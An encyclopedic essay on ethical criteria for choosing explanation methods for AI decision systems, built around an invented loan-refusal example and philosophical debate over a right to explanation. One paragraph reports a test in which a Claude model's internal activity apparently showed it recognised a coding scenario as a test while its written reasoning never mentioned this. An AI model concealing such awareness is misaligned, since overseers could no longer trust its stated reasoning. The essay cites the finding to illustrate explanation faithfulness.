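# Ethical criteria for choosing explanation methods for AI systems

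## Explanation methods and the moral choice among them

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why an artificial intelligence (AI) system gave a certain output, or how it behaves in general. Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. People who are refused tend to want reasons, as do the engineers who build the systems, the staff who work with them and the officials who inspect them. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops these methods.

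Two explanation methods applied to the same decision can both produce true explanations, yet leave the same person with different ideas of what went wrong and what to do next. The choice of method is partly a moral one because whoever makes it decides what someone else gets to know.

### Why a model can be opaque

An AI system's model is the part that turns inputs into an output. Most models today are made with machine learning. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a large collection of numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that the designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Even its makers may therefore be unable to say how it reaches an output.

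A model is opaque when people cannot follow its workings. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this to secrecy and complexity. A lender may keep its model secret to protect a trade secret, or because it fears applicants will learn to game it. Publishing the model would end the secrecy but leave the complexity, since a person who received a million numbers still would not understand why they produced a refusal.

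An expert cannot understand a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, simply by examining its units one at a time. These units, called neurons, often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. Studying only the model's inputs and outputs is also insufficient because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models can give identical outputs while one relies on a sound pattern and the other on a shortcut that will fail when circumstances change.

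### The families of method

One remedy is to use an interpretable model, such as a points scorecard or a short decision tree, that is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. The reader sees that calculation directly, rather than through a second procedure that might misrepresent it. Mittelstadt's strictest version of interpretability requires that a single person can comprehend the entire model. Because human memory is limited, only fairly simple models with few inputs meet this standard. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, must give up to use models this simple.

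Most methods for explaining opaque models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model is finished. One common kind, feature attribution, gives each input (or "feature") a share of the credit or blame for an output. The result is a list of positive and negative numbers for a loan application, or a map of the most important pixels for a photograph. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides up the output using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. Attribution shows which inputs mattered but not how the model used them. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

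A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate an opaque one. Building it requires no access to the opaque model's internals. An analyst feeds the opaque model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce them. People then study the tree. LIME, a widely used method, builds an imitation only for the neighbourhood of a single case. People read the weights of that small model as a feature attribution, so surrogate models and feature attribution overlap. Mittelstadt treats the imitation as a tool for deriving statements about the original model and warns against mistaking it for the explanation itself. A closer imitation will be harder to understand or will hold for a narrower range of cases, and people who do not know where it is inaccurate can be misled.

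A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued for it using the example of a loan refused at an annual income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help the person concerned understand the decision, find grounds for contesting it, and learn what to change to get a better result. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. A counterfactual describes how the decision depended on facts outside the model. In the usual definition, which *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) repeats, it is the closest alternative input that yields a different outcome. A decision can have several counterfactuals, because the person may welcome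 several outcomes and there may be several ways to reach each.

Example-based explanations compare the case in question with other cases, such as the past applicants whom the model treats as most similar, a typical member of a category, or the training examples that most influenced the output. A loan officer can then judge whether the comparison is a good one, but the explanation does not show the steps between the examples and the output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that explanations built from real cases can also expose sensitive details about the people in the training data.

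Other researchers analyse a model's internals directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They typically find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies some concept, alter it, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the word "blue" appears. If altering it also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, the researchers have causal evidence about what it does. Because most neurons respond to several concepts, much current work first splits the activity into thousands or millions of simpler components. Barez and colleagues say these methods support the strongest claims of any family, but they also acknowledge that the analyses take a great deal of time and computing power, that they often capture only part of the mechanism, and that some of the components may play no causal role.

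For now, the readers of such analyses are trained specialists. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, describes an attempt to reach more readers. One copy of a language model turns internal activity into ordinary text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. The texts are readable, but some contain invented details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in its source. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the texts and tries to corroborate them by other means before fully trusting them.

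People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, or read its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before the answer. This takes no expertise, and the result is usually fluent. But fluency can mislead, because an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it seems to people) differs from its faithfulness (how accurately it describes what the model did). Anthropic found a gap between the two when it tested whether a Claude model would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, readings of the model's internal activity contained signs that it represented the situation as a test, although its text never mentioned this. The readings can be wrong, so the figure is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how often they occur.

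### One refusal and three true explanations

A small invented case makes the differences easier to see. An imaginary lender computes

score = 40 + income − 2 × debt − 10 × missed payments

with income and debt in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 5 and one missed payment. She scores 50, and the lender refuses her. A real credit model might have hundreds of inputs. This one is short so that anyone can check an explanation against the true calculation, though for the applicant it stays opaque as long as the lender keeps it secret.

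The scorecard would show her the whole formula and that she fell ten points short. A feature attribution that starts from a clean record would show that her debt and her missed payment each took ten points off her score. A counterfactual explanation would show that the lender would have approved her if her income had been 40.

These explanations are all true, but each could lead her to do something different. After seeing the attribution, she might check whether the missed payment is a clerical error. After seeing the counterfactual, she might look for better-paid work, because it draws her attention to her income, which the attribution did not list among the things that cost her points. Only the full formula would let her ask whether one missed payment should count as much as ten thousand of income.

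Accuracy rules out false explanations but doesn't settle which of the true ones a refused applicant should get. Giving her all of them creates other problems. A long list can hide the one item she could use. Martens and colleagues imagine an applicant who receives a hundred important features when a $200 rise in income would have been enough. A lender that keeps adding explanations will also reveal its model in time, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) expect firms to resist this in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

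Barocas and colleagues examined this choice in American credit law, which requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A lender may work out these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average successful one, so they tend to be her most serious weaknesses. A counterfactual instead identifies a small change that would have led to approval. Both methods respect her autonomy, but in different senses. A lender who gives principal reasons treats her as someone entitled to know what counted against her, while one who gives a counterfactual treats her as someone with plans to make. Barocas and colleagues found no natural way to choose between the two and noted that people rarely discuss the choice or even recognise it.

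Someone on the lender's side usually chooses the explanation, and the lender has its own interests. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a woman she would have got her loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan request. This is true, but the bank withholds a shorter explanation, which is that the model would have approved her if she had been a man. Selection can also happen without ill will, because engineers build their own view of what an explanation is into the methods they design. According to *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025), seemingly small technical changes to a method can correspond to important differences in these underlying assumptions, and deployers who ignore the assumptions when choosing a method run a risk.

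### One decision or overall behaviour

The applicant's explanations so far are local, meaning they concern one decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its decisions or a large class of them. The same family of methods can produce both kinds. For example, an analyst can fit a surrogate to the whole model or only to its behavior near one case. Counterfactuals are nearly always local, although *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* also identifies a global type.

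Local and global explanations cannot replace each other. If the lender's model treated women worse than men with the same finances, one woman's list of reasons might not reveal it, because the pattern would appear only across many applicants. A global explanation of the lender's policy might not tell her what decided her own case.

Martens and colleagues separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". An explanation method of either scope can answer the first question but not the second, which is about the world. A model can predict repayment well from inputs that don't affect it, so an applicant who mistakes an explanation of the model for an explanation of her own finances may work to change things that have no effect on her ability to repay.

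### Who the explanation is for

The deployer normally selects the method, but at least four kinds of people need the explanation. Developers build and repair the model. Operators, such as doctors or loan officers, work with its output. Auditors, inside the organisation or at a regulator, check the model. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the refused applicant.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than a hundred publications to list what such groups want. It uses almost the same classes, but with regulators in place of auditors and deployers as a separate group. Developers want to verify that a system works as intended and to improve its performance. Operators want a usable system and want to know when to trust it. Decision subjects care most about fair and ethical treatment, and regulators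 about trustworthiness and being able to say who is to blame for a mistake. Deployers want their staff to accept the system and want to stay within the law.

No single method can satisfy this list, even if its explanations are presented differently to each audience. Langer and colleagues expect a decision subject to ask whether the system treated her fairly, which calls for a local explanation, and a regulator to ask whether the system is fair in general, which calls for a global one. Audiences also differ in expertise. Technical detail that helps an experienced developer can hamper a novice's understanding, and even an interpretable model may be understandable only to people with some training.

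Sometimes an explanation that serves one group harms another. When members of the same team gave people extra information about an automated system for selecting job candidates, people found the system more transparent but accepted it less. A regulator who demands openness and an employer who wants acceptance would judge that result in opposite ways. Explaining a selection test may also help one candidate but spoil the test, if the explanation shows later candidates how to game it.

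The evidence for the details is thinner than for the general point. Most publications in the review claim that explanations help with a given need, but few tested this. Where a publication did not state which group had which need, Langer and colleagues assigned it themselves, mostly by common sense. Still, later work divides the methods along similar lines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns LIME to developers and adjudicators and counterfactuals to the people affected. For regulators and fairness auditors, it lists tests of whether a model is sensitive to a named concept. These tests can reveal proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Each method has drawbacks, though. LIME's results are unstable, counterfactuals can show people how to game the system, and a concept test works only if someone has already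 defined the right concept.

### Four criteria

If audiences have legitimate but conflicting needs, a deployer needs to judge an explanation method by more than its popularity with engineers. The main moral criteria are honesty, autonomy, fairness and accountability.

Honesty requires that an explanation be faithful to the model and that nobody select or frame it in a way that leaves its reader with a false belief. The bank that left sex out of its explanation met the first condition but not the second. Mittelstadt gives a similar case from law school admissions, where a single explanation could highlight a model's dependence on ethnicity, entrance exam results or earlier grades. A school could hide the model's dependence on ethnicity by choosing an explanation that highlights one of the other two.

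An explanation serves autonomy when it helps people make their own decisions with an adequate understanding of the situation. For the decision subject, autonomy includes being able to object and having recourse, which is the practical ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Cheon (2025) emphasises in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that operators' autonomy is also at stake. A loan officer who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one is liable to over-reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong.

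Fairness applies separately to the model and to the explanation. A method should help people find out whether protected characteristics improperly influence decisions, directly or through a proxy, and its explanations should be equally accurate and useful for different groups. Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system having a desirable property and people being able to tell whether it does. Explanations mostly help with the second. If a lender learns from an explanation that its model discriminates, it still has to change the model to remove the discrimination.

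Accountability here means that someone can establish who is answerable for a decision and require them to justify or correct it. Explaining the model is only part of this. The applicant would also need to know who adopted the formula, who can overrule it and where to appeal, and no explanation method can extract those facts from a model. The method also depends on the lender's record-keeping, because nobody can compute an explanation later unless the lender stored the inputs and the version of the model used to refuse her application.

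## Who is owed an explanation, and why

The lender in the credit example could give the applicant any of three true explanations. To choose between them, it has to know what it owes her. A counterfactual may be enough if it owes her a better chance next time, but it is little help if the lender owes her a justification, because it leaves out whether the rule was reasonable.

Philosophers have defended a moral right to explanation on several grounds, which call for explanations with different content. Other philosophers deny that any general moral right exists. Whether the law grants a right to explanation is a separate question. A right is stronger than a good reason to explain because it obliges a lender, for example, to explain even when it would rather not. Anyone who defends such a right therefore has to show that the benefit justifies the burden.

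### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh's *The right to explanation* gives the most developed argument. It starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. for a crime that nobody will name. He cannot contest the charge, and he could not have avoided it by behaving differently, because he never learns the rules. Vredenburgh describes a similar real case in Washington, D.C., where the school system used a complex, secret model to identify weak teachers and fired some of them. The teachers could find nobody to explain why.

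These people lack informed self-advocacy, a set of abilities to present one's interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. Vredenburgh divides it into representation, agency and accountability. Representation is having a say in what the rules are. Agency is planning one's conduct under the rules, such as by spending years qualifying for a job. Accountability is getting decision-makers to correct their mistakes and unfair decisions. Agency depends partly on accountability, since a long plan makes sense only if one can expect the institution to correct its errors. The refused applicant exercises representation if she argues that ten points is too much for one missed payment, agency if she pays off her debt before reapplying, and accountability if she makes the lender delete a missed payment that it recorded by mistake.

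Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation to institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others and discretion in applying the rules, while knowledge of the rules and the facts is spread across the organisation. Those in charge may abuse their position, or they may do harm unintentionally because they know too little about the interests of the people below them. These risks matter less when a person is free to leave. An institution is non-voluntary in the relevant sense when it has coercive power over a person, or when it distributes something that justice requires people to have a fair chance of getting. The applicant can leave this lender, but she cannot easily do without credit in a society where people on low incomes need it to get an education.

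Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right limits a decision-maker's discretion and must pass three tests. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose burdens tolerable enough that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement. Opaque models and tangled bureaucracies threaten this interest, so most of the difficulty lies in meeting the second and third tests.

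Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people often need an explanation even when they have evidence that something went wrong. Such evidence, which an auditor could publish, is the simplest alternative to an explanation. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Most people in Behm's place, without a lawyer in the family, would not have recognized the signs of possible discrimination. Similarly, a woman who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score can do little with that fact alone. If she also learns that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, she can argue that it is a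 poor one.

The harder test is whether a useful explanation would be too burdensome. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, and a detailed one may be useful only to people who can pay an expert to read it. The lender could tailor an explanation to each applicant, but it would then have to collect a lot of data about her and document the decision in great detail. Vredenburgh instead proposes that decision-makers owe people a high-level description of their rules, and that experts help people use it for free. Her model for the expert is the welfare caseworker. When Indiana tried automating its welfare system, claimants received notices reading "failure to cooperate" and no longer had anyone to call to ask which signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also spot patterns of unfairness that no single claimant could.

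The person's aim determines what must accompany the rules. To object to a rule or contest a decision, she needs a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, she needs a causal explanation, which gives the rule and a generalisation, true of the population, about what tends to produce the result the rule rewards. In lending, that result is repayment, so the generalisation would describe what makes borrowers more likely to repay, without detailing how the model handled her application. Vredenburgh expressly distinguishes causal explanations from the counterfactuals that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. She sees an added advantage in causal explanations because people who act on the causes of repayment become better borrowers, whereas people who act on a proxy may only look like better ones.

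Vredenburgh's argument mostly supports using an interpretable model or a surrogate for the whole model, together with a justification and some social science. This is awkward for a deployer choosing among the best-known methods, because LIME and counterfactuals explain single outputs.

Vredenburgh argues that knowing a system's general rules can help people catch mistakes in their own cases. The evidence is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. It issued false debts to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without being told how the system had handled their individual cases.

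In that case, though, the rule itself was faulty. Suppose instead that the credit formula is sound but the lender's record is wrong, because the applicant never missed a payment. If she has the exact formula, she can work out that she should have scored 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 and passed, so she knows that the lender holds some false fact about her. If she has only a high-level description ("we consider income, debt and payment history"), she can't work this out. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where more is at stake, and she treats credit as an entitlement, for which an explanation of every refusal is appropriate. The applicant needs such an explanation because the basic content of the right would not be enough for her.

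### Trust and continuing consent

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from consent. Someone who accepts a company's terms agrees to a particular use of her data as it is described to her. A surgeon can often describe an operation fairly completely beforehand, but a company that trains models on personal data cannot do the same for its use of the data, because it does not yet know which data the model will rely on or what the model will infer from them. If consent means governing oneself with adequate information, this consent is defective from the start.

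Kim and Routledge propose treating informed consent as an invitation to trust, much like a promise. In their view, a company that asks customers to rely on it in matters neither side can foresee becomes answerable for them. Customers need evidence to trust the company reasonably, and its willingness to explain itself afterwards is the right kind of evidence.

They derive two claims from this. People whom the system has harmed or wronged can claim a remedial explanation, which establishes what happened and who must put it right. It also makes a genuine apology possible, since that includes an account of what went wrong. Their example is Jamie Hansson, whose husband received an Apple Card credit limit twenty times higher than hers, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. The company's representative blamed the algorithm. People who have not been harmed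 are still entitled, on request, to an updating explanation of what the company has done with their data. Trust ought to change with the evidence, and a customer who hears nothing cannot judge whether to keep trusting the company. Updates also help people who suspect a wrong find out whether one occurred.

The trust argument covers people whom Vredenburgh's leaves out. Kim and Routledge would give an update to someone whose data helped train the lender's model, even if she never wanted a loan, though her update would be less specific than the applicant's.

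They also say exactly what the content would be for a simple model. Let the decision be a weighted sum,

y = β₀x₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

where each x is a characteristic of the applicant and each β is the weight that training has given it. A generic explanation names the characteristics with the largest positive and negative weights. A specific explanation names those with the greatest impact, which is the weight multiplied by the applicant's own value, βx. In the credit formula the weights are +1 for income, −2 for debt and −10 for missed payments. The applicant's impacts are +30, −10 and −10.

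Raw weights can mislead because they depend on the units used. If the lender recorded income in single units of currency instead of thousands, the weight on income would fall to 0.001 without changing any decision. Kim and Routledge therefore assume that the analyst has first put all the characteristics on a common scale with an average of zero. If the applicant earns less than the average person in the lender's data, her income now counts against her, although it did not in the attribution that started from a clean record. The lender still has to choose a comparison, and the argument from trust gives no basis for that choice.

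Kim and Routledge accept that the right to an explanation is much weaker where an organisation may properly act without consent. They also reserve the most specific explanation for cases of harm or wrongdoing. If the lender applied its formula correctly, it can maintain that the applicant was disappointed but not harmed or wronged, and offer her only a moderately specific update, even though she might need the full detail to show otherwise.

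### Agency

Other arguments are based on a person's ability to make plans and act on her own reasons, rather than on consent. A patient needs to know her chances of recovery to decide about surgery. A hospital that withholds them does something close to lying, since either way she decides without knowing them. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a machine or a person made the decision. A doctor who gives a diagnosis by telephone and hangs up without explaining it wrongs the patient as much as an unexplained output would. A person is owed an explanation when the missing information concerns something central to her life and some person or institution is responsible for providing it.

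The content of an explanation should depend on the kind of "why" the person is asking. When a loan applicant asks "why did you refuse me?", the lender can give a cause, such as that the model took off ten points for a missed payment. The lender can also give a reason, such as that people who have missed one payment are more likely to miss another and the lender thinks it fair to count this. Someone deliberating about her life mainly wants the reason. A feature attribution gives a cause, so a list of SHAP values would not fulfill the lender's duty to explain. A loan officer who could defend the rule in plain words would come much closer to fulfilling it.

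A more precise version of the argument distinguishes practical agency, the ability to carry out one's plans, from cognitive agency, the ability to reach one's own view of what has happened. Two American screening cases illustrate the difference. In one, an Arkansas woman lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company had confused her with someone of the same name in Illinois who faced drug charges. She later found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports on her. She needed information she could act on, such as which entry was false and where it came from, and a company willing to correct it.

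Carmen Arroyo wanted her son to move in with her after an accident left him unable to walk or speak. The landlord's screening software reported, without details, that he had disqualifying records, although he had no criminal conviction. By the time she learned the basis of the report, she could do nothing useful with it. She was still owed the explanation, because it was for her to judge what kind of wrong this was.

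Practical agency requires specific and sometimes technical information, but only where it would help the person correct or soften the result. A counterfactual is a natural choice. Cognitive agency requires less detail and applies in more situations. For example, a loan applicant who cannot raise her income or clear her debt, and whose record of a missed payment is accurate, cannot use a counterfactual. The lender would still owe her the facts she needs to judge how she was treated: that a formula made the decision, which factors it weighted most heavily, and where it is known to go wrong.

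An obvious objection is that almost any information bears on somebody's plans. Defenders reply that claims to an explanation apply only to significant parts of a person's life, and that other considerations can outweigh them. What counts as significant is vague. An insurance premium might or might not qualify, but a refusal of credit easily can.

### Due consideration

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties are epistemic, and here they discuss accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and morally inadmissible evidence. Others are practical and concern the rule that leads from the evidence to a decision. They count such violations as a weighty consideration against opaque systems, which leaves open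 that other considerations could outweigh them.

Suppose the applicant missed her payment while she was in hospital and had written to tell the lender, but the formula has no input for her letter. Even if the lender showed her the whole calculation and she could follow every step, the explanation would not make up for the lender ignoring relevant evidence it had.

If the lender owes the applicant consideration, a loan officer or auditor on the lender's side needs an explanation first. They have to know what the model takes into account and what it leaves out before anyone can tell whether the applicant was properly considered. An interpretable model would show this best, though a global account of the inputs and their effects might be enough if it were accurate. A counterfactual would not be enough, because it can be true of a model that decides on worthless grounds.

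### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that those in power must justify its use in terms that the people subject to it could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They also object to demanding more justification for certain automated decisions than people expect in similar areas of social and scientific policy.

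This has considerable force in the case of the credit refusal, where the applicant chiefly wants a correct and fair decision. A lender that rechecked every refusal against the original records, tested its approvals for bias and heard appeals from anyone might find a falsely recorded missed payment without explaining a single score. These safeguards would also protect applicants who never read explanations. And if the real model has hundreds of interacting inputs, there may be no accurate account of her case that the applicant could follow.

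Yet some errors are visible only to the person concerned. A lender's records can agree with one another and all be wrong, as the Arkansas woman found when company after company held false reports on her. Vredenburgh adds that an appeals process is useless to people who do not know whether they have grounds to appeal. Karlan and Kugelberg grant that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. That claim is partly empirical, and it could be true of automated decisions in general but false of credit and background checks, which depend heavily on facts about a person's past. The complaint about singling out automation also has limited force against Vredenburgh's argument and the arguments from agency, which apply to human decision-makers too.

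Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, develops the objection that automated systems cannot give the explanations people want from them. On her account, one can at least partly explain a decision by identifying something that made a difference to it, at the level of detail the questioner needs. For example, a mortgage applicant might learn that she was refused because she lacked a long-term loan history. The lender might value a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it goes with being well off, and the applicant needs to know which reason applied to judge whether the refusal was fair. Taylor doubts that an automated system has such reasons to give, and compares the request to asking a cloud why it rained. She recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, she considers that sufficient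 grounds to act, whatever the cause.

Taylor defines a reason explanation as one that cites the decision-maker's own motives, and a formula has none. Vredenburgh, however, asks for normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of a rule, and a lender can give those even if a training procedure set the formula's weights. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect the reasons of the company using it, but notes that companies often hide those reasons. A right to explanation could make companies disclose hidden reasons, though it could not supply reasons that don't exist. Taylor's objection is therefore strongest when the lender can justify a weight only by saying that it improved the predictions.

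Examining outcomes would expose discrimination that shows only across many applicants, but the applicant would not learn from outcomes whether her file contains a mistake. Taylor herself leaves it unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, is sceptical of post-hoc explanations of single outputs, such as those from LIME and SHAP. He distinguishes outputs that people can check by other means from those they cannot. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, for example, and an explanation of such an output may still be scientifically useful because it can suggest features for researchers to study. But no test can show whether a hiring system chose the best candidate, since someone it passed over might have done better. In such cases, people should be evaluating the considerations behind the choice. Robbins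 argues, however, that a post-hoc explanation translates patterns that people cannot articulate into words, and that its readers are like people judging a translation from German without knowing any German. Because the explanation adds a second opaque process to the first, he thinks it unlikely to have any ethical value.

The credit refusal does not fit neatly into this scheme. Whether someone repays is a fact, but a lender observes it only for people it lends to, so it will probably never learn whether refusing this applicant was a mistake. She therefore depends heavily on knowing the considerations behind the refusal, and if all she gets is a set of LIME weights for a model that nobody understands, Robbins's warning applies in full. The warning has less force against a counterfactual, because anyone with access to the model can enter an income of 40 and see whether it approves her. It does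 not apply to the scorecard at all, because Robbins sets interpretable models aside. His argument gives the lender a reason to prefer a model whose considerations people can read directly, but it does not show that the applicant has no claim to know them.

### When the criteria have to be discovered

Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, challenge the argument from self-advocacy most directly. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone can check it independently. Reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended environments, where decision-makers have to discover their criteria and can't set them in advance. This conflict arises in human decisions, and a structurally similar one arises in AI systems.

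An editor may have a gift for spotting good novels but be unable to state beforehand what makes a novel good. If her employer required reasons that a rejected author could check, she might fall back on length and genre, and choose worse. A lender could face the same pressure if its model finds an unfamiliar pattern among hundreds of inputs that predicts repayment. If the lender may use only the parts of the pattern it can explain in checkable terms, it has to discard the rest.

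Other applicants would bear part of the loss, because at a given level of lending, a less accurate model rejects more people who would have repaid. Giving one person an explanation could therefore mean that another is refused a loan. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself justify a general right to an explanation, since a general requirement would systematically lower the quality of decisions. Where organisations do owe a full explanation, they owe it for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

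This objection does not affect the three-input formula, because the lender has already set its criteria and could disclose them without making the score less accurate. For a lender with a complex model, the objection depends largely on how much worse an explainable model would predict on the lender's own data. If the difference is negligible, the objection no longer applies. If it is large, Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque procedure that distributes a high-stakes entitlement when people have no chance to understand how to meet its rules, while Cordasco and Véliz would require a further reason. The applicant might still have such a reason. She could ask for proof that the lender applied a lawful rule, or for a comparison with similar applicants, and a lender that had invited her trust might owe her the account that Kim and Routledge describe.

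### From ground to content

A lender can use these arguments without settling whether any of them establishes a right to an explanation, because even under a weaker duty, it would have to decide what to explain. More than one argument may hold at once. The table applies each one to the credit refusal.

| Ground | Who has the claim | What the lender would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Informed self-advocacy | People subject to a hierarchy they cannot avoid | The scoring rule and the reasons for it, general findings about what makes repayment likelier, and a free adviser |
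| Trust and continuing consent | Everyone whose data the lender uses, with more detail for those it wronged | An update on how it used the data; after a wrong, the inputs with the most impact and the name of whoever must put it right |
| Acting on one's own reasons | People for whom the decision is central to their plans | The lender's reasons, in words the applicant can follow |
| Practical agency | People who can still correct or soften the result | The facts on file, a counterfactual and a way to correct errors |
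| Cognitive agency | People whose lives the decision seriously affects | The fact that a formula decided, its main factors and its known weaknesses |
| Due consideration | The applicant, though the lender's staff and auditors need the explanation first | An account of the evidence the model uses and the evidence it ignores |
| Legality and fairness | People with a question about the lawfulness or equal treatment of the decision | Proof that the lender applied a lawful rule, and a comparison with similar applicants |

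## From moral and legal claims to testable requirements

The arguments for explanation describe in general terms what the lender should provide, such as its reasons in words the applicant can follow. The lender, the applicant and a regulator could all agree on this and still disagree about whether a particular letter provides it, so they need requirements specific enough that an explanation method can fail them.

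A testable requirement specifies who the reader is, what the reader should be able to do with the explanation, how someone will check this, and what result counts as failure. "Respect the applicant's autonomy" specifies none of these. A testable version might be that, after reading the letter, most refused applicants can name a change that would get them approved, and that the lender's model does approve them when someone enters that change. The counterfactual about an income of 40 would pass the check against the model, but only a trial with readers would show whether people understand it.

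The requirement to "be fair" has to be split in two before anyone can test it, because the model and the explanation can each be unfair. For the explanation, Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, compare fidelity, their word for faithfulness, between groups. They define it as the share of cases in which the explanation predicts the same output as the model. Suppose the lender explains its decisions with a surrogate tree that agrees with the model for 95% of men and 80% of women. For one woman in five, the tree predicts a different decision from the one she received, so it cannot explain that decision. The lender could rule out any method with a gap of more than five percentage points.

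Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also measure how complex an explanatory rule is by counting its conditions, and they check whether similar applicants get similar explanations. Such measures need careful interpretation, because a surrogate could agree with every decision in a sample by relying on postcodes when the model relies on income. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. The measures also don't determine what score is good enough, so the lender has to set the pass marks, and it should do so before it knows which method would pass.

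### Choosing what to explain

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on guidance that sorts explanations by content into six types: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The ICO's *Task 1* recommends that an organisation nearly always start with the rationale for the decision and who is responsible for it. The organisation then adds other types according to the sector and the possible harm, and records its reasons.

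For a tool that filters job applications, the ICO adds a fairness explanation, because a model might favour people from all-male schools if many successful executives attended one. For a tool that helps radiologists find cancer, the ICO adds a safety and performance explanation. The depth of explanation should depend on the stakes, so a system that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer needs less explaining than one that sorts patients in critical care.

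For the credit refusal, the ICO guidance would probably lead the lender to explain the rationale, who is responsible, what data was used and something about fairness. It usefully makes the lender name someone who is answerable. But a list of SHAP values and a counterfactual would both count as a rationale, and the guidance sets no standard for judging whether either is adequate. The ICO says that prioritising types of explanation is not an exact science, and that some people will want the types the organisation left out. A British lender should also check the 2020 guidance against the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions are now in force.

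Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, get closer to choosing a method. They ask who needs the explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. "Who" means developers, operators, decision subjects or validators such as auditors, and the designer notes how much each knows about the field and the technology. Under "what", they compare methods by scope, cost, how much access to the model each method needs, and whether it describes the model's behaviour or its internal mechanism. "How" is a choice between numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools. They suggest counterfactuals for operators, validators and decision subjects, and surrogates for developers and validators, but only as starting points.

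Dhar and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical hospital whose model predicts which patients with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The explanation is for a clinician who knows little about machine learning, has to act quickly and wants help deciding whether to intervene. The hospital has full access to the model but little money for explanation tools. Since the clinician needs to understand one patient's prediction and the method must be inexpensive, they choose SHAP, presented as a ranked bar chart with a sentence of text.

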